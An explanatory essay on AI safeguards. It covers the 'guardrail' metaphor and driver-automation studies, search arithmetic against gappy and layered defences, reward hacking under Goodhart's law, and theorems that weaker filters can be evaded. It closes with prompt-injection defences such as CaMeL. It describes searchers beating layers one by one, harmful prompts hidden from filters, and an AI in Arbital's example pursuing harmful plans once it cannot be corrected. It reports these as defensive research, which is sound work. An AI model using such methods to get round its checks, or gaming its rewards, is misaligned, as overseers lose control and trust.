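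According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of people asked about "Autopilot", Tesla's name for its automated system, thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it. For each of the other four system names, 33% or fewer thought so. Six percent thought they could safely nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the other systems.

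One of the other four was Cadillac's Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and uses a camera to check that they are looking ahead. But Tesla's manual called Autopilot's steering a "hands-on feature". Drivers who judged the systems by their names were therefore more willing to let go of the wheel with Autopilot, which required them to hold it, than with Super Cruise.

The name mattered less for some other behaviours. IIHS's *Driving automation research program* (2022) reports that the share of people who thought it safe to talk with a passenger ranged from 60% to 68% across the five names. The share who thought it safe to keep a foot away from the pedals was 37% for both "Super Cruise" and "Autopilot".

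The survey gave respondents only a name, while a Tesla owner also has a manual, dashboard warnings and experience of driving the car. Some respondents may have recognised the name and answered from what they had heard about Teslas. The survey also recorded people's opinions rather than how they drove.

"Autopilot" comes from aircraft, where the pilots remain responsible and keep monitoring the instruments. A listener who knows this could draw roughly the right conclusion about a car. But people draw inferences from a metaphor based on what they believe about the original object, and most people know little about cockpits or how guardrails are crash-tested.

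### The same car under two names

Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, tested names for a driving system on people who then drove a car equipped with it. They recruited 90 drivers who had never used such a system and gave them all the same Cadillac with its badges covered. They told some drivers that the system was called "DriveAssist" and others that it was called "AutonoDrive". Both groups' training materials contained the same safety information, but the AutonoDrive version emphasized what the system could do. It showed a smiling driver with her hands behind her head, and its video's narrator read the limitations quickly in a flat voice.

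After the training, all but two of the 90 participants knew that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over. Yet the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the car would avoid a collision in each of the eight situations on the questionnaire, including one with a deer walking towards the lane. They were also more likely to believe, wrongly, that the system responded to vehicles behind and beside the car, and they were more willing to eat or talk on the phone while using it.

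So people can know the correct rule and still overestimate the machine. The same could happen with AI. A manager may agree that no guardrail is perfect and still expect a particular one to catch nearly everything. But because Singer and Jenness changed the name, the pictures, the emphasis and the tone of voice together, their experiment shows that the combination matters but can't isolate the effect of the name.

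Driving the car did not correct these mistakes. After everyone had driven about 31 miles on a motorway, many of the differences between the groups persisted and some grew, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020), which sponsored the research. Confidence rose even among those who had received the cautious training. In the DriveAssist group, the share who wrongly believed the system would slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%.

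Earlier studies that Singer and Jenness review suggest when experience corrects people's expectations. Beggiato and Krems gave 51 people different descriptions of a cruise control system and had them use it on three simulated drives. Trust fell among those whose description had left out the system's problems, and by the end they trusted it less than the other groups did. In a later study, 15 drivers used a similar system on real roads for two months and tended to forget limitations they had been told about but never encountered. Drivers seem to revise their expectations when they see the system fail. Someone who asks a chatbot ordinary questions will seldom see its filter fail, even if the filter would do poorly against a determined attacker.

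Inflated trust can also change what people do. A German simulator study by Körber and colleagues, which Singer and Jenness also describe, gave some participants an introduction meant to raise their trust in a self-driving system and others one meant to lower it. The high-trust group looked away from the road more, took over more slowly in an emergency and was more likely to crash. However, the introductions differed by far more than a name.

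In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) explored how the metaphor used for an AI agent shapes what people expect before they use it and, through those expectations, how they judge it afterwards. A study of safeguards should likewise question people before and after use, since the driving experiments show that expectations can move in either direction.

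### How to test "guardrail"

These experiments used beasts, viruses and the names of car features. A test of "guardrail" could be fairly simple. Participants would read about an AI agent that answers a company's email and a program that checks each outgoing message and blocks any that contains a customer's private data. They would also read that, in trials with ordinary messages, the program missed 3 of every 100 that it should have blocked. Only the word for the program would differ between groups. One group would read that it is a "guardrail", and the others that it is a "leash", a "containment system", a "filter" or a "control".

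The participants would then estimate how many of the next 1,000 messages containing private data would get through, first in ordinary use and then if a customer kept rewording requests to extract the data. The stated failure rate implies about 30 in ordinary use, but it doesn't give the number for the persistent customer, because nobody in the trials was trying to beat the program. A reader who pictures a roadside rail might give the same number for both. If people in the "guardrail" group did so more often than people in the "filter" group, the word would have misled them in the way its critics fear.

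To measure willingness to delegate, the researchers should have participants make a real choice rather than only ask what they would do. Each participant could either read the agent's messages before they go out, which takes time, or let the agent send them unread and lose part of the payment for every leak.

Half of each group would see no failure rate, the situation that the word's critics at dxw complained about. If the names changed people's expectations only when the rate was missing, companies could keep the word and publish the rate. If the names changed expectations even when the rate was shown, there would be a good case for changing the word. If they had no effect in either case, the critics would do better to campaign for companies to publish failure rates.

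The earlier disputes suggest some precautions:

- The name should come in the first sentence, where the crime metaphors had their effect.
- Nothing except the name should differ between groups.
- The researchers should decide how to score every answer before they collect any.
- A separate group should rate how strong and how familiar each name sounds, since none of them is neutral.

The experiment would also need to be large. Researchers would need about 215 people per name for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two names at the usual 5% threshold, if the name shifts beliefs by 0.27 standard deviations, as metaphorical words did in the pooled studies. If the true effect is 0.04 standard deviations, they would need about 9,800 per name. A null result from a few hundred people would rule out only a fairly large effect.

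### What the experiments say about experts

The crime experiments used students and online volunteers, and Singer and Jenness chose drivers who were new to the technology. Engineers who build safeguards may respond differently. For them "guardrail" may be a dead metaphor, one so familiar that nobody pictures the original object, just as a network engineer setting up a firewall doesn't picture a wall that stops fire.

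Steen and colleagues list novelty and deliberate use among the conditions that may decide whether a metaphor has any effect. The crime metaphors were fairly novel. In the 2015 ratings of how conventional each word sounded, "beast" scored 33 out of 100, "virus" 40 and "problem" 88. "Guardrail" is now an ordinary technical term in AI, so the crime results may overstate its influence on engineers.

But familiarity could also strengthen a metaphor's influence. Drawing on work by the psychologists Bowdle and Gentner, Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggest that people interpret a new metaphor by comparing the two things it links, and that repeated exposure can leave them with a settled way of thinking about the subject. An engineer used to the word "guardrail" might then assume that safeguards mainly guard against accidents, without picturing a road.

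Researchers could find out whether the word "guardrail" affects engineers by describing a new safeguard to them under different names and having them plan how to test it. If those who read "guardrail" planned fewer deliberate attempts to get past it, the metaphor would still be affecting their work. Asking engineers whether the word affects them would not settle the question. Most participants in the crime experiments said the metaphor hadn't mattered, and in the 2015 data, the word affected people who had forgotten it as much as people who remembered it.

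The metaphor might affect clients' expectations even if it doesn't affect engineers'. When an engineer tells a hospital manager that guardrails are in place, the engineer may be thinking of a classifier with a known error rate while the manager pictures a steel barrier. The experiment would need to include managers too, because they may decide how much work to hand over to the system.

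## Theory: why search defeats an obstacle with gaps

The imagined email filter in the experiment above missed 3 of every 100 messages in ordinary trials, but it could do far worse against a customer who kept rewording requests. Simple arithmetic shows why the two rates can differ so much, and what else we would need to know about a safeguard to work out one rate from the other.

### Banning the best plan

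Suppose a system scores its possible plans and carries out whichever scores highest. Three bad plans score 10, 9.8 and 9.7, and the plan its developers intended scores 6. After the system carries out the plan that scores 10, the developers ban that plan. The system then carries out the plan that scores 9.8, giving up 0.2 points instead of the 4 it would lose by switching to the intended plan. A fix works only if it bans every bad plan that scores above 6 or lowers its score below 6. A penalty of 3 points, for example, would leave the top plan at 7, still ahead of the intended one.

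With three bad plans, three bans would be enough. But if 50 bad plans scored above 6, and the developers had an independent 95% chance of catching each one, they would catch all 50 only about 8% of the time.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article from a wiki that covered AI alignment, explains why this kind of patching might never end. In its example, programmers build an AI to make people happy, and at first it tells jokes and helps take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it gains the option of giving people heroin. The programmers penalise that, and the best remaining plan is to give people cocaine. They penalise every known drug, and the best plan becomes inventing a new one. Later plans involve paying humans to administer the heroin, and then advertising it. Eventually the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish and all seems well. But it keeps improving, and it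 reaches the worst plan only when nobody can edit it against its will any more.

Arbital predicts this pattern only when three conditions hold. The system has to be searching for whatever meets some criterion, so that a plan much like the banned one will probably meet it too. The options have to be too varied for anyone to list every plan similar to a banned one. And the developers have to be unable to state exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses is too simple to cause trouble. A rule against playing in the centre holds because anyone can check the other eight squares and see that none has the same effect, but in most real settings nobody can make that check.

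Arbital recommends listing the kinds of plan a system may use and forbidding the rest, instead of listing what it may not do. In the example with scores, developers who allowed only plans like the one that scores 6 would rule out the plan that scores 9.7 even if they didn't know about it. The drawback is that this also rules out any good plan that nobody thought to approve.

The sums apply wherever something selects by score, so a developer who patches a flawed grader and resumes training is in much the same position as the programmers in the story. One commenter on the article objected that the problem counts against one design and is little evidence about AI in general, because a machine that maximizes a goal minus some improvised penalties looks so obviously unworkable that sensible developers wouldn't build it. That is a fair point about the happiness machine, but it doesn't cover other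 systems that select by score.

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong suggests an alternative to adding rules one at a time. Armstrong imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owners tell it not to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and they add a rule about blue vases, then red ones. The robot would do better to treat the rules as examples and learn what they have in common, which is that it shouldn't break vases. Armstrong asks, but doesn't answer, whether a system that had learned not to break vases, vacuum the cat or bleach paintings could work out that it also shouldn't imprison small children.

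In the comments, one reader was hopeful because neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits their examples, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that the simplest rule can be the wrong one. For example, if people reward a system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may fit the examples better than "do what people want". A third recalled Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's early AI program, which produced strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, after a rule change blocked one of its strategies, Eurisko found a similar one.

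Refusal training is close to what Armstrong describes, since developers hope the model will learn a general rule from its training examples. Such a rule may cover the plans that score 9.8 and 9.7 even if nobody listed them. But it must also cover every other bad plan that scores above 6, or the system will choose one the rule doesn't cover.

### One gap in a thousand

Suppose there are 1,000 possible routes past a safeguard, and each is open with probability 0.001, independently of the others. Something that takes one route at random gets through 0.1% of the time. A searcher that can try them all gets through if at least one is open, which has probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

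If engineers halve the gap rate to 0.0005, the searcher's chance of success falls to 39%, but trying 2,000 routes raises it back to 63%. When gaps are rare, the chance of success depends almost entirely on the gap rate multiplied by the number of routes tried. To hold someone who tries 1,000 routes to a 0.1% chance, the engineers would need a gap rate of one in a million. And unlike a driver who hits a weak spot in a guardrail by accident, an attacker who finds an open route can keep using it until somebody closes it.

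The figure of 63% depends on the routes being independent, and real ones often aren't. Ten ways of rewording a request may all fail because the filter detects the topic. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out that today's mass cyberattacks typically all fail or all succeed against a given target, because every copy tries the same thing. In the extreme case, all 1,000 routes are open or shut together, and trying them all is no better than trying one. If the routes come in ten families of 100, and each family is open or shut as a block, the searcher's chance of finding an open route is about 1%. The average number of open routes is one in all these cases, so correlation of this sort makes breaches rarer but leaves more routes open when one occurs.

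Other kinds of correlation help the searcher. Closing one gap may open another. For example, retuning a filter for one language may make it worse at another. In the worst case, exactly one of the 1,000 routes is open. Each route still has a 0.001 probability of being open, but a searcher who tries them all always gets through.

A safeguard that fails 0.1% of the time in ordinary use could therefore let a persistent searcher through 0.1%, 1%, 63% or 100% of the time, depending on how its gaps are related. The critics at dxw were right to ask for failure rates, but a client who expects attackers would need rates from tests where someone is searching for gaps.

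### What a layer is worth

Developers often respond to gaps by adding layers. If three layers each miss 1% of what they should stop, and they fail independently, only one blind attempt in a million gets past all three. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". It proposes multiplying the miss rates and correcting the result wherever the layers don't fail independently.

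Multiplying also assumes that the searcher has to beat every layer at once. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, shows how much that matters with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion tries on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, they can solve the dials one at a time, in about 500 tries.

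A searcher who can tell how far each attempt got can work through the layers one at a time. With three layers that each miss 1% of attempts, this takes about 100 tries per layer on average, or 300 in all. Lohn's formula for the number of failed tries, n(1 − p)/p for n layers that each miss with probability p, gives 297, which excludes the three successful tries.

| Layers, each missing 1% | Average tries if the searcher must beat all at once | Average tries if the searcher can beat them one by one |
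|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 300 |
| 4 | 100,000,000 | 400 |

A fourth layer multiplies the blind searcher's work by 100 but adds only a third to the work of a searcher with feedback. So it can matter a good deal whether a system reveals which layer stopped an attempt. The figures in the right-hand column also depend on each layer staying beaten once the searcher has beaten it.

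Lohn is more hopeful than a reader of the table might expect, because each failed try gives the defender a chance to notice. If the defender notices 1% of failed tries and throws the attacker out whenever that happens, the attacker will get through all three layers only about 13% of the time. Lohn also considers a much larger case with 100,000 separate attackers and 15 layers, where each layer takes 20 tries on average to break and the defender has a 5% chance of catching each try. Lohn puts the chance that any attacker gets through at less than 5%.

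That calculation is too optimistic because it gives every attacker the average number of failures, when some of the 100,000 will be lucky and fail much less often. Allowing for luck raises the chance of at least one breach to about 99%. But a modest number of extra layers can still make up for a huge number of attackers, as Lohn concludes. With 30 layers instead of 15, the chance falls to about 0.02%. This holds only if, as Lohn assumes, the defender repairs every broken layer after catching someone and the attackers don't share what they learn.

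Layers of defense add less protection when their failures are correlated. Three filters built on the same model and trained on the same examples will tend to miss the same things. Suppose each still misses 1% of inputs overall, but one input in 1,000 is of a kind that all three miss. About one blind attempt in 1,000 then gets through, instead of the one in a million expected if the misses were independent, and a searcher who works out what kind of input it is will get through every time. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore recommends safeguards that rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted sensor or learned component can't defeat them all. For example, a bank's limit on what an agent may spend and a filter that reads the agent's messages are far more independent than two copies of a chatbot checking a third.

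### Swiss cheese

In the best-known picture of layered safety, the psychologist James Reason (2000, *Human error*) compares each layer of defence, such as an alarm, a surgeon or a procedure, to a slice of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because an accident happens only when holes in many slices briefly line up.

The Swiss cheese model agrees well with the one-in-a-million calculation as a picture of accidents, provided the layers fail independently. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that the model draws attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". Reason was explaining mishaps in places like hospitals, where a wrong dose of a drug might by chance reach a nurse who is too tired to spot it.

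A searcher can find a hole in the first slice and then start on the next, so it doesn't have to wait for the holes to line up. The moving holes in Reason's picture would help a defender. If the holes moved after every attempt, whatever the searcher had learned would be useless, and the odds would return to one in a million. But the holes in a trained filter mostly stay where they are until someone retrains it, which gives a searcher time to map them.

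### Murphy's computer and Satan's

Computer security engineers have distinguished accidents from opponents for decades. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham wrote about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges computers use to identify each other and approve transactions. A protocol may consist of only two to five messages, yet researchers routinely find mistakes in well-known protocols years after publication. One flaw went unnoticed for 12 years and another for 17.

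Anderson and Needham attribute this to an opponent who can alter messages at will. The designer is in effect programming a computer that gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. They call it Satan's computer and contrast it with Murphy's, an ordinary unreliable machine on which anything that can go wrong will. In his foreword to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, Schneier makes the same distinction between reliable software, which has to withstand random faults, and secure software, which has to withstand someone who keeps trying to make it fail.

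When a system fails only by chance, the most common faults tend to show up first, so engineers can fix those and watch the failure rate fall. These fixes help much less against an opponent, who needs only one of the faults that remain. Anderson gives an example in *Why Information Security is Hard* of a product with a million bugs. A defender with 10 million hours of testing a year finds 100,000 of them, while an attacker with far fewer resources finds one. The defender has only a 10% chance of having found the attacker's bug.

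The opponent can also choose where to look for weaknesses. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banking systems and electricity meters in which the great majority of security failures came from blunders in design and management. Attackers rarely broke the encryption, even where a wealthy attacker could have. The strength of a safeguard's strongest part is therefore a poor guide to how well the whole safeguard will hold.

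A training process can settle on a flaw in the grader that random checks would almost never find, so in this respect it is more like Satan's computer than Murphy's, even though it has no malice.

People in the field sometimes conclude that attackers need only one hole while defenders have to be perfect. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor objects that this makes any imperfect defense sound worthless, as if a security team's only job were to find and fix bugs. Lohn's model supports the objection, because a layer that every attacker eventually beats may still delay them long enough for someone to notice. Limiting what an AI agent is allowed to do also reduces the harm from a successful jailbreak, even if it doesn't make jailbreaks rarer.

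### Goodhart's law and unhackable proxies

A grader's score has a similar problem because it is a proxy, and a proxy tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimize for it. This is known as Goodhart's law. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) trace it to a 1975 paper on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. One of their examples is universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings.

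The arithmetic for routes also explains much of Goodhart's law. Suppose a grader is nearly always right, but one answer in 1,000 is a bad one that it marks higher than any good answer. Someone who picks a single answer at random will get one of these bad answers 0.1% of the time. Someone who has a model write 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest mark will get one about 63% of the time. The harder people select on the grader's marks, the more often they select its mistakes. Skalse and colleagues describe cases in which the proxy and the true reward rise together at first, but then the true reward suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

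They wanted to know when a proxy would be immune to this. In their terms a policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. J₁(π) is the true reward that the policy earns on average, and J₂(π) is its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, the proxy prefers π although π′ is really better. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

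Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that gives a point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both of the others. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it sometimes scores a better and a worse plan equally but never ranks the worse one higher.

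That safety disappears once the robot is allowed to act at random. Suppose one policy is to toss a coin and clean the attic on heads, which earns half a point on average from both the proxy and the owner. Another policy is to always clean the kitchen, which earns nothing from the proxy and a full point from the owner. The proxy now gives the first policy a higher score, even though the second is better for the owner.

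Skalse and colleagues prove that this is no accident. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which means roughly that it includes some policy together with every slight change to that policy's probabilities. On such a set, if two rewards are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same score, then

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) exactly when J₂(π) < J₂(π′).

To be safe from hacking, a useful proxy has to rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, so any useful proxy that simplifies the true reward can be hacked.

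The proof relies on average reward being a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Each reward therefore has one fixed direction in which it rises fastest, like a compass bearing on a flat field. Suppose a walker's true aim is to go north-east and the proxy counts only distance north. Walking west and very slightly north then raises the proxy but reduces progress north-east. Such a path exists whenever the two bearings differ and the walker can step in any direction.

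Restricting the system to a finite list of policies helps. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any such list with real differences between its members, some useful proxy is unhackable even though it doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. The robot without the coin is an example. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because those sets still contain open sets.

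The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and what the system does in it. Even when those assumptions hold, "hackable" means only that a bad pair of policies exists. Training may never find that pair, and the loss may be tiny if it does. The definition also counts pairs that don't matter in practice. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy reward would give no credit for solving climate change, which makes it hackable, even though the robot won't learn to solve climate change by training to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Experiments are needed to measure how often training finds such pairs.

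Later work uses a looser test. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a result as reward hacking only if the optimized policy earns less true reward than an existing base policy, such as typical human driving for a self-driving car. The padded answers described earlier would count, since their true value fell from 7 to 6.2. By this standard, a flawed proxy can still be worth optimizing. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that its method rules out reward hacking in this sense. People who want a guarantee may therefore do better to ask for a policy that is no worse than the base policy than for a proxy that can never mislead.

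### Filters weaker than the model

Companies usually want a filter to use much less computing power than the model it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no such filter can work. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computing time to solve, however many processors work on them at once. A model with enough time can solve the puzzle and read a harmful request inside it, but a filter that has to answer much sooner can't detect that the puzzle is there.

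Let G be a source of innocent prompts, and let the model need computing time of about t for each token, or piece of a word, that it writes. Ball and colleagues show that there is a source of harmful prompts, G′, and a model, M′, such that M′ gives harmful answers to prompts from G′, while every filter F that runs much faster than the model satisfies

|Pr[F accepts a prompt from G] − Pr[F accepts a prompt from G′]| ≤ δ,

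where δ shrinks towards zero as the puzzles get larger. "Much faster" means that the filter's running time grows more slowly than t^ε, for some fixed ε between 0 and 1. If such a filter accepts 99% of innocent prompts, it has to accept close to 99% of the harmful ones. Almost all innocent prompts get the same response from M′ as from an ordinary model, so everyday testing would be very unlikely to expose it.

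The result requires several assumptions:

- The filter has much less computing time than the model.
- The filter can't see the model's internal workings when it judges a prompt.
- Time-lock puzzles of the kind used are as hard to solve as cryptographers believe.
- Innocent prompts are varied enough for a harmful one to pass as one of them.

The theorem shows only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues built M′ to look for hidden puzzles and act on them, and they grant that it may be contrived. The theorem doesn't show that any model now in use behaves like this, that an attacker could find prompts of this kind for a given product, or that filters are useless against the requests people really send. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, attackers stole more than $60 million on the Ethereum network through a flaw previously regarded as a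 theoretical curiosity. That is a good reason to take the result seriously, but one theft doesn't show how often contrived weaknesses become real.

A second theorem covers filters that read the model's answers, even filters with more computing time than the model. It applies only where harm is hard to recognise, because an output filter for obvious harm is easy to build. Ball and colleagues have in mind cases like a complicated business plan that saves money by quietly shutting out certain kinds of customer. In the proof, however, they define harm so that no efficient filter can detect it. The theorem therefore shows that undetectable harm is possible, but not that any familiar kind of harm is undetectable.

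Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model, and that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. Their proofs don't fully support this, since a filter that fails on some models may work well on others. Their case is stronger against the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, where a second AI vets an agent's actions. Bengio and colleagues accept that this guardrail has to be as intelligent as the agent it checks. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with a trustworthy system that capable would still run the untrusted one.

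Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by limiting prompts so that the assumption about varied prompts no longer holds. A general chatbot has to accept almost anything people might type, so users have many ways to disguise a request. If a bank's service accepts only twenty fixed questions, users can't disguise a request, because a simple program can check each one against the list.

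## Theory and engineering: obstacles that hold against search

The best case for the containment metaphors is that some fixed obstacles do stop a capable searcher, and a few have withstood decades of expert attack. The list of permitted questions in the bank's twenty-question service is a passive obstacle, but a customer who searches for a way past it by rewording a request won't find one.

### Why encryption holds

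Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. AES is the most widely used cipher of its type, and its AES-128 version uses a 128-bit key. Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so there are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker with a billion computers, each trying a billion keys a second, would take about 5.4 trillion years on average to find the right key, roughly 390 times the age of the universe.

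The arithmetic of gaps still applies, but here it favours the defender. One extra bit doubles the number of keys, so the attacker needs twice as many computers to search them in the same time. Near misses don't help the attacker, because a key with 127 of its 128 bits correct produces gibberish, just as a completely wrong key does. If the attacker could test each bit separately, as with Simon's faulty safe, 128 tests would be enough.

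These figures assume that an attacker can do no better than try keys one after another, which nobody has proved for AES. Cryptographers trust the cipher because they have looked for shortcuts since before it became an American standard in 2001 and have found none that threatens it in practice.

AI models have now joined that search. AES-128 scrambles its input in 10 rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much margin is left. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model made the best known attack of its kind on the 7-round version 200 to 800 times faster. But the attack requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 inputs of the attacker's choosing, which Callas (2026) said is not going to happen, in a mailing-list post titled *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*.

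HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, did worse, although it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years as a candidate for an American standard. In about 60 hours, the model found a hidden symmetry that cut the estimated work of breaking the smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger HAWK keys remain impractical to attack, but they would have to be twice as long to give the security their designers intended. Nobody was relying on HAWK yet, and the review exists to find such flaws. HAWK's keys seemed long enough until the model found a better method than guessing, so a large number of possible keys is reassuring only when many capable people and machines have looked for a shortcut and failed.

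In practice, encryption seldom fails because the cipher is weak. The same model had earlier found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, and Anthropic attributes them to programmers' mistakes in implementing the algorithms. The bank and meter surveys that Anderson and Needham cite support the same conclusion.

Careless handling can also make a key easy to obtain. Suppose someone chooses a password of eight lower-case letters, and software turns it into a 128-bit key. An attacker who knows this has only about 209 billion passwords to try, and one computer testing a billion a second would finish in three and a half minutes. An attacker who persuades an employee to hand over the key doesn't have to search at all, and neither does an AI agent with permission to read the file where the key is stored.

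### Denying whatever is not allowed

Suppose a company lets an AI agent send email about a project. One rule could forbid it from emailing any of 50 known competitors. Another could allow it to email only the four people on the project team. Both rules are fixed, and a short program could enforce either.

The first rule lets the agent write to every address not on its list, including one that a competitor sets up tomorrow. The second rule blocks that new address even though nobody at the company has heard of it. The first rule also lets confidential email reach any competitor the company forgot to list, possibly without anyone noticing. A colleague left off the second rule's list will probably complain about receiving nothing, so the company can fix the list.

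Security engineers call the second approach default denial, and Arbital recommends it for an AI's plans. Its drawback here is that the agent can't answer a new customer until somebody adds their address.

Default denial also depends on each permitted item being what the list's author thinks it is. If one of the four addresses is a mailing list with outside subscribers, the agent can write to strangers without breaking the rule. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) notes that coding agents use lists of both kinds to decide which commands may run. The same problem can arise there, because a permitted command that can start other commands allows much more than its name suggests.

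### What a proof covers

A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which parts of memory each program may use. A computer-checked mathematical proof shows that the seL4 kernel behaves exactly as its specification says. The proof rules out whole classes of common mistakes, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Further proofs show that the kernel enforces the boundaries between programs.

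A guardrail's crash tests cover a few cases and can reveal only the faults that those cases trigger, but a proof can rule out every fault of a given kind. The seL4 proof covers every sequence of requests that a program could make to the kernel, so a program cannot find one that makes the kernel depart from its specification, however many it tries.

That is true only while the proof's assumptions hold. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets them out, and these are the main ones:

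- The hardware works as the proof's model of it describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of low-level assembly code are correct on ARM processors, with a similar amount on others, and so are about 1,200 lines that start the kernel.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are either absent or well behaved, which means that someone has to verify the software that drives them.
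- Secrets don't leak through timing, meaning that no program can infer a secret from how long an operation takes. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover such leaks.

The forum answer *Which code is verified?* explains that the kernel's build options determine which files the proof covers. In its example, all the code for one family of processors fell outside the proof. The specification also lets the system's owner decide who gets access to what. If an administrator gives a program network access, a correct kernel will let the program use it.

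seL4's developers don't regard the list of assumptions as a weakness. It tells reviewers to concentrate on a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines, and it can get shorter. The original seL4 paper, Klein (2009), had to assume that the compiler, which translates the source code into machine instructions, was correct. On some processors an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output, so that assumption is no longer needed.

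### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

Attackers can hide instructions in the emails or web pages that an AI agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. Developers can train a model to ignore such instructions, but it may still follow some of them. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose limiting the harm from these mistakes by building agents so that untrusted text, once read, cannot trigger any action with harmful effects. They accept that an agent built this way can no longer take on arbitrary tasks.

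In one example, a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the boss. The assistant fixes the steps and the recipient before it opens the calendar. A malicious calendar entry can still change what the email contains, but it can't redirect the email or add another step.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) takes this further. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. One language model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted material, and writes a short program for the task. A second model reads the untrusted material, but it has no tools and can only return values, such as an email address from a message. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the software checks these records against a policy and allows or refuses the call.

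Because the plan is a program, other software can check it before it runs. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, maps the paths a plan could take and checks that all of them follow rules such as never disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. It treats every loop as if it could repeat any number of times, so it rejects some safe plans.

CaMeL's security results are good, but agents complete far fewer tasks with it. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL with 15 freely available models on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Attacks succeeded in 2,322 of 13,935 trials against undefended agents and in 20 against CaMeL. Without attacks, the undefended agents completed 59.4% of their tasks, and those using CaMeL completed 24.9%.

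Part of that loss comes from the models rather than the principle. Thirteen of the 15 models were small, and with one model 68% of CaMeL's runs ended without a working program. Xu and colleagues designed CapLite to require less programming skill from the model. It lets the agent send, pay or change something only if the user's request states whom or what the action affects, and it refuses any tool it can't classify. With CapLite, no attack succeeded in the same 13,935 trials, and the agents completed 28.1% of their tasks.

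The main attack in these trials used wording fixed in advance, so the counts are weak evidence about an attacker who adapts. The reason to expect CapLite to hold against such an attacker is that its design prevents an injected instruction from adding an action, whatever the wording. The count of zero also covers only attacks that aimed to trigger an action. The researchers left out twenty other test cases that tried to plant a sentence in the agent's answer to the user, which CapLite doesn't defend against.

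In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested a related Microsoft design called FIDES, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They counted 152 genuine successes for the attacker against a basic agent and none against FIDES with its policies enforced. They also reported that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic agent when both had the same security policies, but it completed far fewer than a basic agent without policies. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack, and how many tasks require the agent to choose its next step after seeing what a tool returns.

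| Setting | Basic agent, no policies | FIDES with policies | Tasks where the next step depends on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

The largest losses are in banking and messaging, where the data most often determines what to do next. Other factors also cause losses. FIDES lost 29 points in travel, which Costa and colleagues attribute to the model's trouble with the extra machinery, and a stronger model did better.

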